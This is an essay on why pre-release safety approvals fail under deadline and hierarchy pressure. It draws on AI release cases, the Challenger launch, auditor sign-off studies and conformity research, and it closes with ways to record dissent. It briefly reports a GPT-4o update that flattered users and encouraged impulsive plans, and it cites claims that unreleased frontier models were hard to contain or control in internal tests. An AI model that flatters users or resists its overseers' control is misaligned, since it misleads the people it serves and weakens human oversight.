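OpenAI's directors say Altman overstated what the joint safety board had approved for GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 he told them the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement was a factor in his dismissal. Her testimony is good evidence of what troubled the directors but weaker evidence of what Altman said and why, partly because in the published excerpt the lawyer described the incident and she simply agreed.

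Murati gave a first-hand account of a second incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo, in a video deposition shown to the jury in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined as general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

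This episode can be mistaken for a skipped review, but Murati's testimony suggests that GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her saying that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Of the three sworn witnesses on this incident, only Murati claimed to know whether it did. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had written about the episode in a 52-page memo for the independent directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". But in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he doesn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB, or whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

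The three people who testified under oath to Murati's account are close to being one witness. Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that part of his memo came from Murati, and that he never spoke to Kwon about it. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect", quite possibly the same ones. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

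Murati's history with Altman and OpenAI also complicates her testimony, though it doesn't make her account false. She supplied much of the material against Altman, then became the first person to sign the employees' letter threatening to resign over his removal, and she now runs a competing company. Her testimony also leaves some room for a misunderstanding, because a busy executive can remember a lawyer's qualified answer as a simple one. OpenAI's general response was that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati about the lawyers.

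If Murati's account is right, the approval requirement held because she was suspicious enough to check with the person whose opinion Altman had quoted. It is risky to rely on one senior person's suspicion. As chief technology officer, she could check easily, but an engineer three levels down who heard from the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared a model would probably have gone ahead with the launch.

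Even a model that went through the board may not have had a very rigorous review. In her deposition, Toner said the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She also said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about not being told. The directors may have had no formal right to approve ChatGPT, so releasing it without telling them didn't necessarily break any approval rule. But it shows how little they could have done to check Altman's other statements about safety reviews.

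### Objections that were edited or outweighed

Reviewers can also finish their work on time, object, and be overruled. The most disputed example is Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023, when the company was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that April that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that the director of the reviewing group had then changed the employees' risk assessment, removing the recommendation against release and playing down the dangers.

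The director agreed that she had changed the document, but said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had actually added risks to it. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

A manager is entitled to overrule two reviewers, and she may have been right to correct their analysis, but using the same document to do both was a problem. If the senior leaders read only the edited assessment, they could not have known that two specialists wanted to block the launch, and might have overruled them without realising it. If, as her explanation suggests, Google asked reviewers to list the risks but not to judge whether those risks were acceptable, their names on the assessment were never evidence that they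 approved of the release.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a much clearer case, because the company published its own account of the mistake. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before release, the new version had done well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and so no score to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

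OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Nothing in its account suggests that anyone threatened the testers, and they seem to have expressed reservations rather than dissent. The pressure came from the evidence package, which made launching look like the objective choice and waiting look like a matter of taste. OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. That gives testers' concerns some weight, though someone still has to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch.

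### Several approvals for the same bad rules

Requiring more people to sign off does not necessarily prevent a bad decision. In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One passage allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

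Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The approvals covered content rules rather than a particular model, but the people who gave them were doing much the same job as people who sign off on a model's release.

The document is strong evidence that the approvals took place but weak evidence of what the approvers thought. Some may never have read that page, and others may have assumed that another department was responsible for child safety. In a separate article the same day, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If so, people had a reason to keep quiet, but that doesn't show that any approver noticed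 the passage and withheld an objection. If the passage contradicted company policy all along, as Meta said, several departments had approved something that their own rules prohibited.

The table sorts the cases by how the gate failed.

| Case | How the gate failed | Who approved | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Too little time | No named approver; the Safety Advisory Group advised | Anonymous staff; OpenAI's representative confirmed the single week |
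| OpenAI models, 2025 | Too little time | No named approver | Anonymous staff and testers |
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | No review before public use | Nobody on the joint board beforehand | Campbell's sworn testimony; Microsoft's reported reversal |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Clearance misreported | The joint board, for one of the three | McCauley's sworn answers |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Clearance misreported, then corrected | The model went through the joint board, by Murati's account | Murati's sworn, first-hand testimony |
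| Main Bing launch, 2023 | Warning overruled | A predecessor of the joint board, by Microsoft's account | A newspaper report |
| Bard, 2023 | Objection removed from the assessment | A group of senior Google leaders | Anonymous staff; the director confirmed that she changed the document |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Reservations outweighed by test scores | OpenAI, with no individual named | OpenAI's own published account |
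| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Several approvals, none of which stopped the rules | Legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist | An internal document that Meta authenticated |

### Doubts before a release

Nearly all these stories became public after the product launched. Warren and Trahan wrote in 2024 that OpenAI employees appeared to have aired their safety concerns publicly only after a release. A complaint made after release may improve the next review, but it can't affect the launch decision that prompted it.

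Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

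As far as outsiders can tell, neither company's approval process has failed here. The models are unreleased, and an approval process is meant to hold back a model when staff are worried about it (both companies paused some of their work in 2026, as a later section describes). But if either company releases one of these models, its approval will need more explanation than usual, because readers will know that many employees had doubts. They will want to know whether the approvers shared those doubts and, if so, what new evidence changed their minds.

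### Why these cases are a biased sample

Published cases help explain how approval gates fail, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often. If a reviewer asks for three more weeks and gets them, the launch happens three weeks later and no journalist hears about it. As an invented example, suppose a company holds 100 reviews and rushes ten of them badly. If reporters find out about 30% of the bad reviews and 1% of the ordinary ones, they will hear, on average, about three bad reviews and 0.9 ordinary ones. About 77% of the reviews they hear about would be bad, even though 90% of the company's reviews were fine.

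Fear distorts the sample in the opposite direction by keeping real failures out of it. OpenAI's standard exit papers once included a promise never to criticise the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, which few people would do. OpenAI has since dropped the clause and says it never took back anyone's shares, but the worry about speaking up remains. Several safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI defended the dismissals. If fear cut the share of bad reviews that reporters hear about from 30% to 5%, the company in the example would produce one published failure for every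 200 reviews instead of six, and would look much safer without having changed its review process.

The sample also contains more evidence about OpenAI than about its competitors, which doesn't mean that OpenAI has the worst safety reviews. More is known about OpenAI because its directors fell out with its chief executive, many of its safety staff left, and a lawsuit by one of its founders put its executives under oath. Most other developers' internal messages haven't come out in a comparable case. Under cross-examination, Campbell gave what she called her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company, which doesn't appear in the table.

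Lawsuits produce a selective record because each side's lawyers look for incidents that help their client. Musk's lawyers had reason to ask about the model that went to India without a review, but not about models that passed through the board uneventfully. Warren and Trahan made a more useful request in 2024, when they asked OpenAI for a detailed account of every time a product had bypassed its safety procedures and a chart showing who could veto a release and when others could overrule them. A complete list of that kind, together with the total number of reviews, would show how often products had bypassed review, but it would still miss reviews that took place on schedule and ended with a reviewer signing off without really agreeing.

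## How deadlines and rank change what reviewers say

A fixed launch date can gradually lead a doubtful reviewer to sign off. Once a company has announced the date, each day that testing overruns leaves one less day for reading the results. Colleagues may expect reviewers who ask for more evidence to show that the product is dangerous, when normally its makers would have to show that it is safe. A reviewer who sees nobody else objecting has to decide whether to hold up the launch alone. If managers have already spoken in favor of the launch, objecting also means contradicting them.

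The change in what people have to prove causes much of the harm. Suppose a group treats a claim as proved only when it is 95% sure, and it sees a 30% chance that a product is unsafe. It can prove neither safety nor danger, so the launch stops if launching requires proof of safety but goes ahead if stopping requires proof of danger. Which proof is required decides the outcome whenever the group puts the chance of danger between 5% and 95%. Most last-minute doubts fall in that range, because someone who notices a problem the day before a launch has rarely finished testing it.

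### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned the people who had argued about the seals the night before the launch. Its record is much fuller than anything available on an AI release.

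Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned of the forecast on the afternoon of 27 January, about nineteen hours before the scheduled launch. They had about six hours to prepare for the main teleconference with NASA. They wrote some of their charts by hand, and the last ones arrived after the call had begun. The deadline was only part of the reason the evidence was thin. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on a task force studying the seals, had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back into shape, and he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

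Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then asked Joseph Kilminster, the head of Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

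George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. This made Thiokol an approver in practice, so NASA could launch on time only if Thiokol changed its answer. Mulloy objected that the engineers were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* (2026), the Thiokol engineer Bob Ebeling recalls Mulloy asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said that people had taken the remark out of context and that he was questioning whether the shuttle needed a 53-degree limit. The limit would probably have delayed this launch only briefly. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, told the commission that a NASA manager had expected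 mornings in the fifties by Thursday, two days later.

Mulloy denied applying pressure and said he always probed contractors' reasoning. McDonald agreed that NASA's reviewers were usually tough and thought they should be. But in every earlier review he had needed to prove that his hardware was ready, and this time Thiokol had to prove that it wasn't. Lund said that he and his colleagues had tried to prove the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had switched.

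Some of the data supported NASA. Hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75 degrees, so temperature could not be the whole explanation. But both sides were looking mainly at flights with damaged seals. When the commission later counted every flight, it found heat damage on all four launched at 63 degrees or below, and on only three of the twenty launched at 66 degrees or above. The figures already existed on the night of the teleconference, and with another day somebody might have thought to count the undamaged flights too.

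### The private caucus and the signed fax

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, opened it by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using a sketch and photographs of sooty seals. They gave up when they realised nobody was listening.

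Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer in the room, says Mason then polled the executives, but nobody polled the engineers. Mason and two others quickly favoured launching. Lund, the executive in charge of engineering, hesitated, and Mason, who was more senior, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund therefore answered last, after Mason had made clear which answer he wanted, and agreed to the launch.

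Mason justified the change by citing tests in which O-rings still sealed after Thiokol had cut large pieces out of them. This would have been persuasion if it had answered the engineers' concern, but they were worried about the cold, and Mulloy testified that the tests had taken place at ordinary temperatures. Thiokol also had an $800 million contract up for renewal that year and faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts, but the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

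When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the case for launching. NASA's Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Russell still regrets not saying that there was a dissenting view. Boisjoly also disagreed, but he stayed silent because he felt that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide.

Hardy then asked for the recommendation in writing. As the senior Thiokol official at the launch site, McDonald thought he would have to sign it, and he refused. KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) describes what he risked by refusing, including his job and career. The later tributes are simpler than his own testimony a month after the accident, when he told the commission that he had never said on the call that he opposed the launch. Hardy had taken one of his technical remarks as support for it. McDonald also denied that a superior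 had overruled him. He said he had chosen not to sign because the decision belonged to the engineers in Utah who had the data.

After the call, he told the NASA managers in the room that he would cancel the launch. He gave three reasons: the cold seals, ice on the launch pad, and heavy seas around the ships meant to recover the boosters. They replied that these weren't really his problems and that they would pass his concerns on in an advisory capacity.

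McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch, because someone else at Thiokol could sign for the company. Kilminster signed and faxed the form at about 11:45 that night. Mulloy later said he knew nothing of anyone asking McDonald to sign, since Kilminster normally signed such documents. At five the next morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw the signed fax and heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He told no one above him. Four senior officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

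### What a gate could have caught

Several of these failures would have been fairly easy to catch with a rule agreed beforehand.

| Step | What happened | A rule that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Less evidence | Engineers had about six hours to prepare | A serious new concern moves the launch until reviewers have had a set time to study it |
| Reversed burden of proof | Engineers had to show that the seals would fail | Going outside tested conditions requires evidence of safety |
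| Managers first | Three executives answered before Lund, and nobody polled the engineers | Specialists write down their judgements before managers give theirs |
| Fear of objecting alone | Nobody answered when Reinartz asked for disagreement | Every named reviewer must answer yes or no |
| A replaceable signature | Kilminster signed after McDonald refused | The form shows who refused and why, and goes to the person making the final decision |

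The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation, but that is easy to say after a disaster. Hardy said the night before the launch that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. His statement is better evidence, because several witnesses remembered it and he made it when he wanted the launch to go ahead. It suggests that Thiokol would have stopped the launch if it had not withdrawn its objection.

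The fourth rule would also have helped with a separate problem that morning. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its representative told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Rockwell's managers thought this made their opposition clear, but NASA's managers heard a reservation and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof of danger. A simple "go" or "no-go" would have settled what Rockwell meant. (The next section covers formal ways of recording dissent.)

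However, NASA already had an elaborate system of review gates. The certificate of flight readiness that Kilminster signed on 9 January didn't mention the O-ring problems, and neither did the several inches of paperwork from the other readiness reviews. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction six times in a row, and the officials above him didn't know it existed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that people at NASA had come to accept damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had survived them. If she is right, the pressure on the last night explains only part of the decision, and better voting rules would have made little difference to reviewers who no longer saw the damage as a reason to vote no.

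### Auditors who sign for work they haven't done

Challenger was a single decision, and people remember it because it ended badly. In auditing, researchers can measure how often people sign when they shouldn't. An auditor signs for each of the many small steps in an audit. A sign-off is premature if the auditor signs for a required step without completing it, doing another check in its place, or noting that it is missing. Firms budget hours for each task, and auditors generally believe that their promotion depends on staying within the budget.

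Paino, Ismail and Smith (2010), in *Dysfunctional Audit Behaviour*, surveyed 244 Malaysian auditors, from junior staff to partners, and 57% admitted they had signed off prematurely. They also cite a 1977 American survey in which 60% of experienced auditors said they had done so. Willett and Page (1996), in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, questioned newly qualified accountants in England and Wales, and only 22% said they had never used irregular methods to speed up testing. Those who reported shortcuts were more likely to feel short of time and to think their firm accepted such behaviour.

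These surveys mostly asked whether people had ever signed off prematurely, so they are little help in estimating how often it happens. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, found that auditors at the eight largest firms considered the practice "not uncommon" but not frequent.

An experiment from 1996 gives a rate for a particular situation. Bernardi and Arnold, in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, described a fictional auditor to 494 managers and senior auditors at five of the largest American firms. The auditor is checking a client's inventory, has nearly run out of hours, and has asked a supervisor for more time without success. The participants estimated how likely the auditor was to take each of four courses:

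- finish the work and report all the extra hours (33%)
- finish it and report some of them (41%)
- finish it and report none of them (19%)
- sign when the budget runs out, with the work unfinished (7%)

The researchers asked about somebody else because people tend to present themselves as more honest than their colleagues. The answers are still guesses about behaviour.

Even if auditors sign prematurely only about 7% of the time, more than half of them may have done it at some point. If the chance is 6.8% each time and the occasions are independent, an auditor who faces this situation twelve times has a 1 − 0.932¹² ≈ 57% chance of signing prematurely at least once. Twelve is arbitrary, and auditors differ in how willing they are to cut corners, but when people sign often enough, many of them will have had a lapse. When one release depends on many signatures, a few are likely to be premature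 even if every signer is usually careful.

Bernardi and Arnold also varied how far the whole audit was over budget. The estimated chance of a premature sign-off was about the same when the audit was slightly over (6.7%) as when it was well over (6.9%). This doesn't show that time pressure is harmless, because the supervisor had refused more time in every version, so there were no unpressured auditors for comparison.

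By these estimates, most auditors who run out of time finish the work and hide some of the hours. The audit is sound, but next year's budget will be too short again because the recorded hours look sufficient. Similarly, if an AI company's testers meet an unrealistic schedule by working unrecorded weekends, the company will wrongly conclude that the schedule gave them enough time.

Rank affects who can get more time. In the Malaysian survey, 38% of managers and partners said they often requested and obtained a larger time budget, compared with 13% of the staff below them. Of those surveyed, 78% said premature sign-off happened at least sometimes in reviews of a client's internal controls, compared with 16% for cash. Paino and colleagues suggest that auditors have to produce more paperwork when they check cash, which makes a missing step easier to notice. They didn't test this, but it is a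 plausible reason to make reviewers attach their work to the form they sign.

### Fixed dates and early announcements

A model's release date is more like an audit deadline than an audit's time budget. An auditor can go over budget and hide the extra hours, but everyone notices a missed deadline. Senior auditors in the *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* faced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. Junior staff experienced the two about equally.

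When the US securities regulator made companies file their annual reports sooner, the quality of their reported earnings fell, according to *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The decline appeared only where the rule actually cut the number of days available for the audit, which makes time pressure a more convincing explanation than some other change that year. The decline was also worse for smaller companies. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* found that the affected companies became more likely to introduce new errors into their accounts. Neither result shows what individual auditors were thinking when they signed.

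An experiment with audit partners and senior managers comes closest to the position of a reviewer whose company has already announced a launch. Most American public companies publish their annual earnings before the auditors have finished. In *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion*, announcing earnings early made auditors less likely to recommend corrections. The effect disappeared when the client had a strong audit committee, whose directors took an active part in accounting questions and kept in touch with the auditors. Most real committees lack those qualities, so a company can't assume that having a committee is enough. The experiment also suggests that OpenAI's early invitations to the GPT-4o launch party may have influenced its reviewers' judgments.

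Pressure may also affect some kinds of care more than others. *The Effect of Risk Misstatement* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2004) examined two shortcuts auditors take: checking fewer items than planned and accepting doubtful evidence. Under time pressure, auditors used only one of these less when the risk of an error in the accounts was higher. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) reports that auditors in that study cut their samples mainly when the risk was low, while time pressure directly affected their acceptance of doubtful evidence. A hurried reviewer of an AI model might therefore still run all the most important tests but too readily believe a weak explanation for a bad result.

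Inspections show that auditors still often sign opinions without enough evidence, and deadlines are only one possible cause. In 2025, regulators found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022 (Ho, 2026, *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*). According to Sarasin & Partners' *Submission on SSB strategy* (2026), such a finding means that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for the opinion, not that the accounts were wrong.

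### Public answers and private ones

The auditors were mostly short of time. The psychologist Solomon Asch studied what happens when people have time and clear evidence but everyone else disagrees with them. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, places his experiments in the post-war debate about group pressure. In the experiments, people took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched another in length. All but one were actors, and on certain rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke.

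Participants went along with the group in 36.8% of their answers on those rounds, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study*. Most of their answers were still correct, even though everyone else in the room disagreed. About a quarter of participants never went along with the group. Macmillan's *Concept Practice* reports that more than two-thirds did so at least once, which is consistent with the 36.8% figure because it counts people instead of answers.

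Participants who could answer privately were almost always right. This suggests that most who gave a wrong answer aloud knew the right one. But some came to believe that the group must be correct, and others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experiment. Everyone who had conformed underestimated how often they had done so. A reviewer who is asked months later whether they felt pressured into signing may therefore give a sincere but inaccurate answer.

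The pressure weakened sharply if one other person disagreed with the majority. Asch found that this happened even when the other dissenter was also wrong, so the participant seems to have needed someone else to dissent more than someone to confirm the right answer. If Russell had spoken up when Reinartz asked for disagreement, other engineers might have found it easier to do the same. If a rule requires every reviewer to answer, the first objector is less likely to have to speak up unprompted.

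### Why employees keep quiet

People at work usually have more to lose than Asch's participants did. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% recalled at least one time they had not raised an important concern with a boss. Most often, they said they feared being seen as negative or as a troublemaker. Others worried about damaging a relationship, thought speaking up would be pointless, or feared punishment. The sample was small and participants chose which incidents to describe, so the study is better evidence of why employees stay silent than of how often they do.

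Forbidding retaliation addresses only one of those reasons. An engineer who expects no punishment may still stay silent because the last three objections changed nothing. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the unspoken rules that employees follow even under reasonable bosses. Examples include not embarrassing the boss in public, not going over the boss's head, and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The last rule keeps early warnings out of a review, even though it sounds responsible. At Thiokol, Boisjoly spoke up without the numbers NASA wanted, and their absence became the main argument against him.

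### Collecting answers before the meeting

One remedy is to have every reviewer write down a judgement privately before the discussion, and to let the most senior people answer last. For a model release, it might work like this:

1. Reviewers receive the evidence package and have a set time to read it.
2. Each one privately writes "release", "release with conditions" or "do not release", with the main reason and what evidence would change their mind.
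3. Someone outside the launch team locks the answers and circulates the reasons without names.
4. The group discusses the reasons, starting with the specialists and ending with the most senior manager.
5. Everyone answers privately again, and the record keeps both sets of answers.

The second round matters because discussion sometimes changes people's minds for good reasons. If eight of ten reviewers oppose a release before the meeting and only two oppose it afterwards, the record should show which argument or test persuaded the six who changed their position. If the only new information was the launch date, a later reader has good reason to suspect that they were pressured to sign off.

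Laboratory evidence supports having reviewers give their first answer in private. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they wrote their answers down, and links this to the case for secret ballots. Deutsch and Gerard also found that people who had committed to an answer before learning the group's view were much less likely to abandon it. People may cling to a bad answer for the same reason. Asking reviewers to write down what would change their minds lets them change their answer later without losing face.

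In the Delphi method, which is used in forecasting, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies comparing it with ordinary discussion groups. Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. These results are encouraging, but there are few studies, and most of the tasks were estimates with a known answer, which a release decision doesn't have.

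The person running the process should circulate reviewers' reasons before the vote totals. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned what the others preferred paid less attention to the information the others had. An opening slide showing that nine out of ten reviewers favour release could bring back the pressure that the private answers had removed.

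At Thiokol, a private poll would have given Russell a way to register his dissent and shown NASA how many engineers supported or opposed launching. Nobody knows what the count would have been. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, but he also said that some colleagues had since expressed support for the decision. Boisjoly voiced his own objection without a poll, and his managers decided against it. A poll could have changed that outcome only if its results had reached somebody willing to act on them.

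### Appointed critics and real ones

A company worried about silence might instead appoint a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the release whatever they believe. Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only one expert recommendation. The role also gives a junior employee permission to criticise a senior colleague's plan.

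People who really disagree seem to be more useful than people assigned to disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play the part. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. One likely reason is that listeners don't have to wonder whether a role-player has noticed something they missed. They can treat the objections as a formality and feel more confident after hearing them.

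*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result with participants more like a company's reviewers. The study put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. A company choosing reviewers would therefore do better to include someone who already has doubts than to pick only enthusiasts and assign one of them to object.

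Disagreement also helps a group use what its members know separately. Suppose one reviewer knows a safety filter fails on long conversations, a second knows a new feature encourages long conversations, and a third knows the monitoring team won't be ready until next month. Each fact looks manageable alone, so all three favour release. They would see the danger only if they put the facts together. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

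Groups often choose badly when the relevant information is divided among their members. When Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups to choose between candidates for a student election, 83% picked the best candidate if every member had all the information. Fewer than a quarter did if the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate looked worse to each member. Members mostly discussed information they all already had.

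In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested whether dissent helps by asking 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never found the right candidate. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when all those preferences were wrong, partly because they discussed the information more thoroughly. A dissenter can therefore improve a release decision even when wrong about the release, so managers who judge objectors only by whether their predictions come true will undervalue them.

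### Small teams, careless answers and real careers

Private answers are hard to keep private in a small team. If a panel of five includes one virologist, everyone can guess who wrote an anonymous comment about virus experiments. Removing the technical detail would protect the virologist but make the comment useless. A trusted person outside the launch team can collect and summarise the answers, but everyone then relies on that person to protect the reviewers' identities and report their views accurately.

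Privacy can also make people careless. A reviewer who never has to defend an answer may tick "release" after skimming the summary, or object out of general unease without explaining why. Requiring a reason helps, but it makes the reviewer easier to identify. The best compromise may be to hide answers from the group until everyone has submitted one, then ask reviewers to defend theirs under their own names if they feel able to.

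Laboratory results on conformity don't transfer directly to a company. When Perrin and Spencer repeated Asch's experiment with British science and engineering students in 1980, only one answer in 396 conformed to the group's wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found an error rate of 33% among Swiss students, close to Asch's, and 25% when students were paid for correct answers. The amount of conformity evidently depends on who is in the group and what they lose by being wrong. The right answer was also obvious in all these experiments, whereas release reviewers work with ambiguous evidence, and one who defers to a more knowledgeable colleague may be behaving sensibly.

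The larger difference is that Asch's participants could go home and never see the group again. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission about the engineers' objections, and relented only when members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts, according to The Public's Radio. Boisjoly and Ebeling at first spoke to reporters anonymously because they feared for their jobs. A private ballot on the launch decision might not have hidden their views, since their managers had just heard both men argue against launching.

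## Ways to record disagreement alongside approval

Collecting reviewers' judgements in private achieves little if the form they then sign only lets them approve. Suppose ten people review a release. Four agree with it, and three would agree if the company fixed something first. Two think it is a mistake but accept that the decision isn't theirs to make, and one hasn't had time to read about the safeguards. A form with a single signature line could record all ten as approvals.

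Government agencies and auditors have spent decades developing better ways to record disagreement. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), separates procedures that report dissent from procedures that resolve it. Both make sure leaders know that someone disagrees, but a resolution procedure also requires someone to investigate and reach a conclusion. An approval gate needs a resolution procedure, because a company that only files an objection can launch without anyone having considered the objection.

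### NASA: disagreeing with a decision and supporting it

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave some of its engineers and safety officials a chain of authority and funding separate from the projects they oversee. These officials guide dissenters through a procedure now called Formal Dissent, known until 2020 as Dissenting Opinion (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*).

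NASA's governance policy (2023) gives team members three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The middle choice lets an engineer keep working on a project without pretending to agree with the decision. NASA's older *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* offered the same choices and warned that a dissent is "a big deal".

A Formal Dissent goes through these steps:

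1. The dissenter asks for a formal record and resolution of the disagreement.
2. Both sides set out the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the outcome can appeal, level by level, up to NASA's Administrator.

A manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is possible must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above. No general rule requires work to stop in the meantime, though the director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing. A dissenter can still hold up a decision by persuading one of the independent officials, whose formal agreement NASA needs before it accepts a safety risk.

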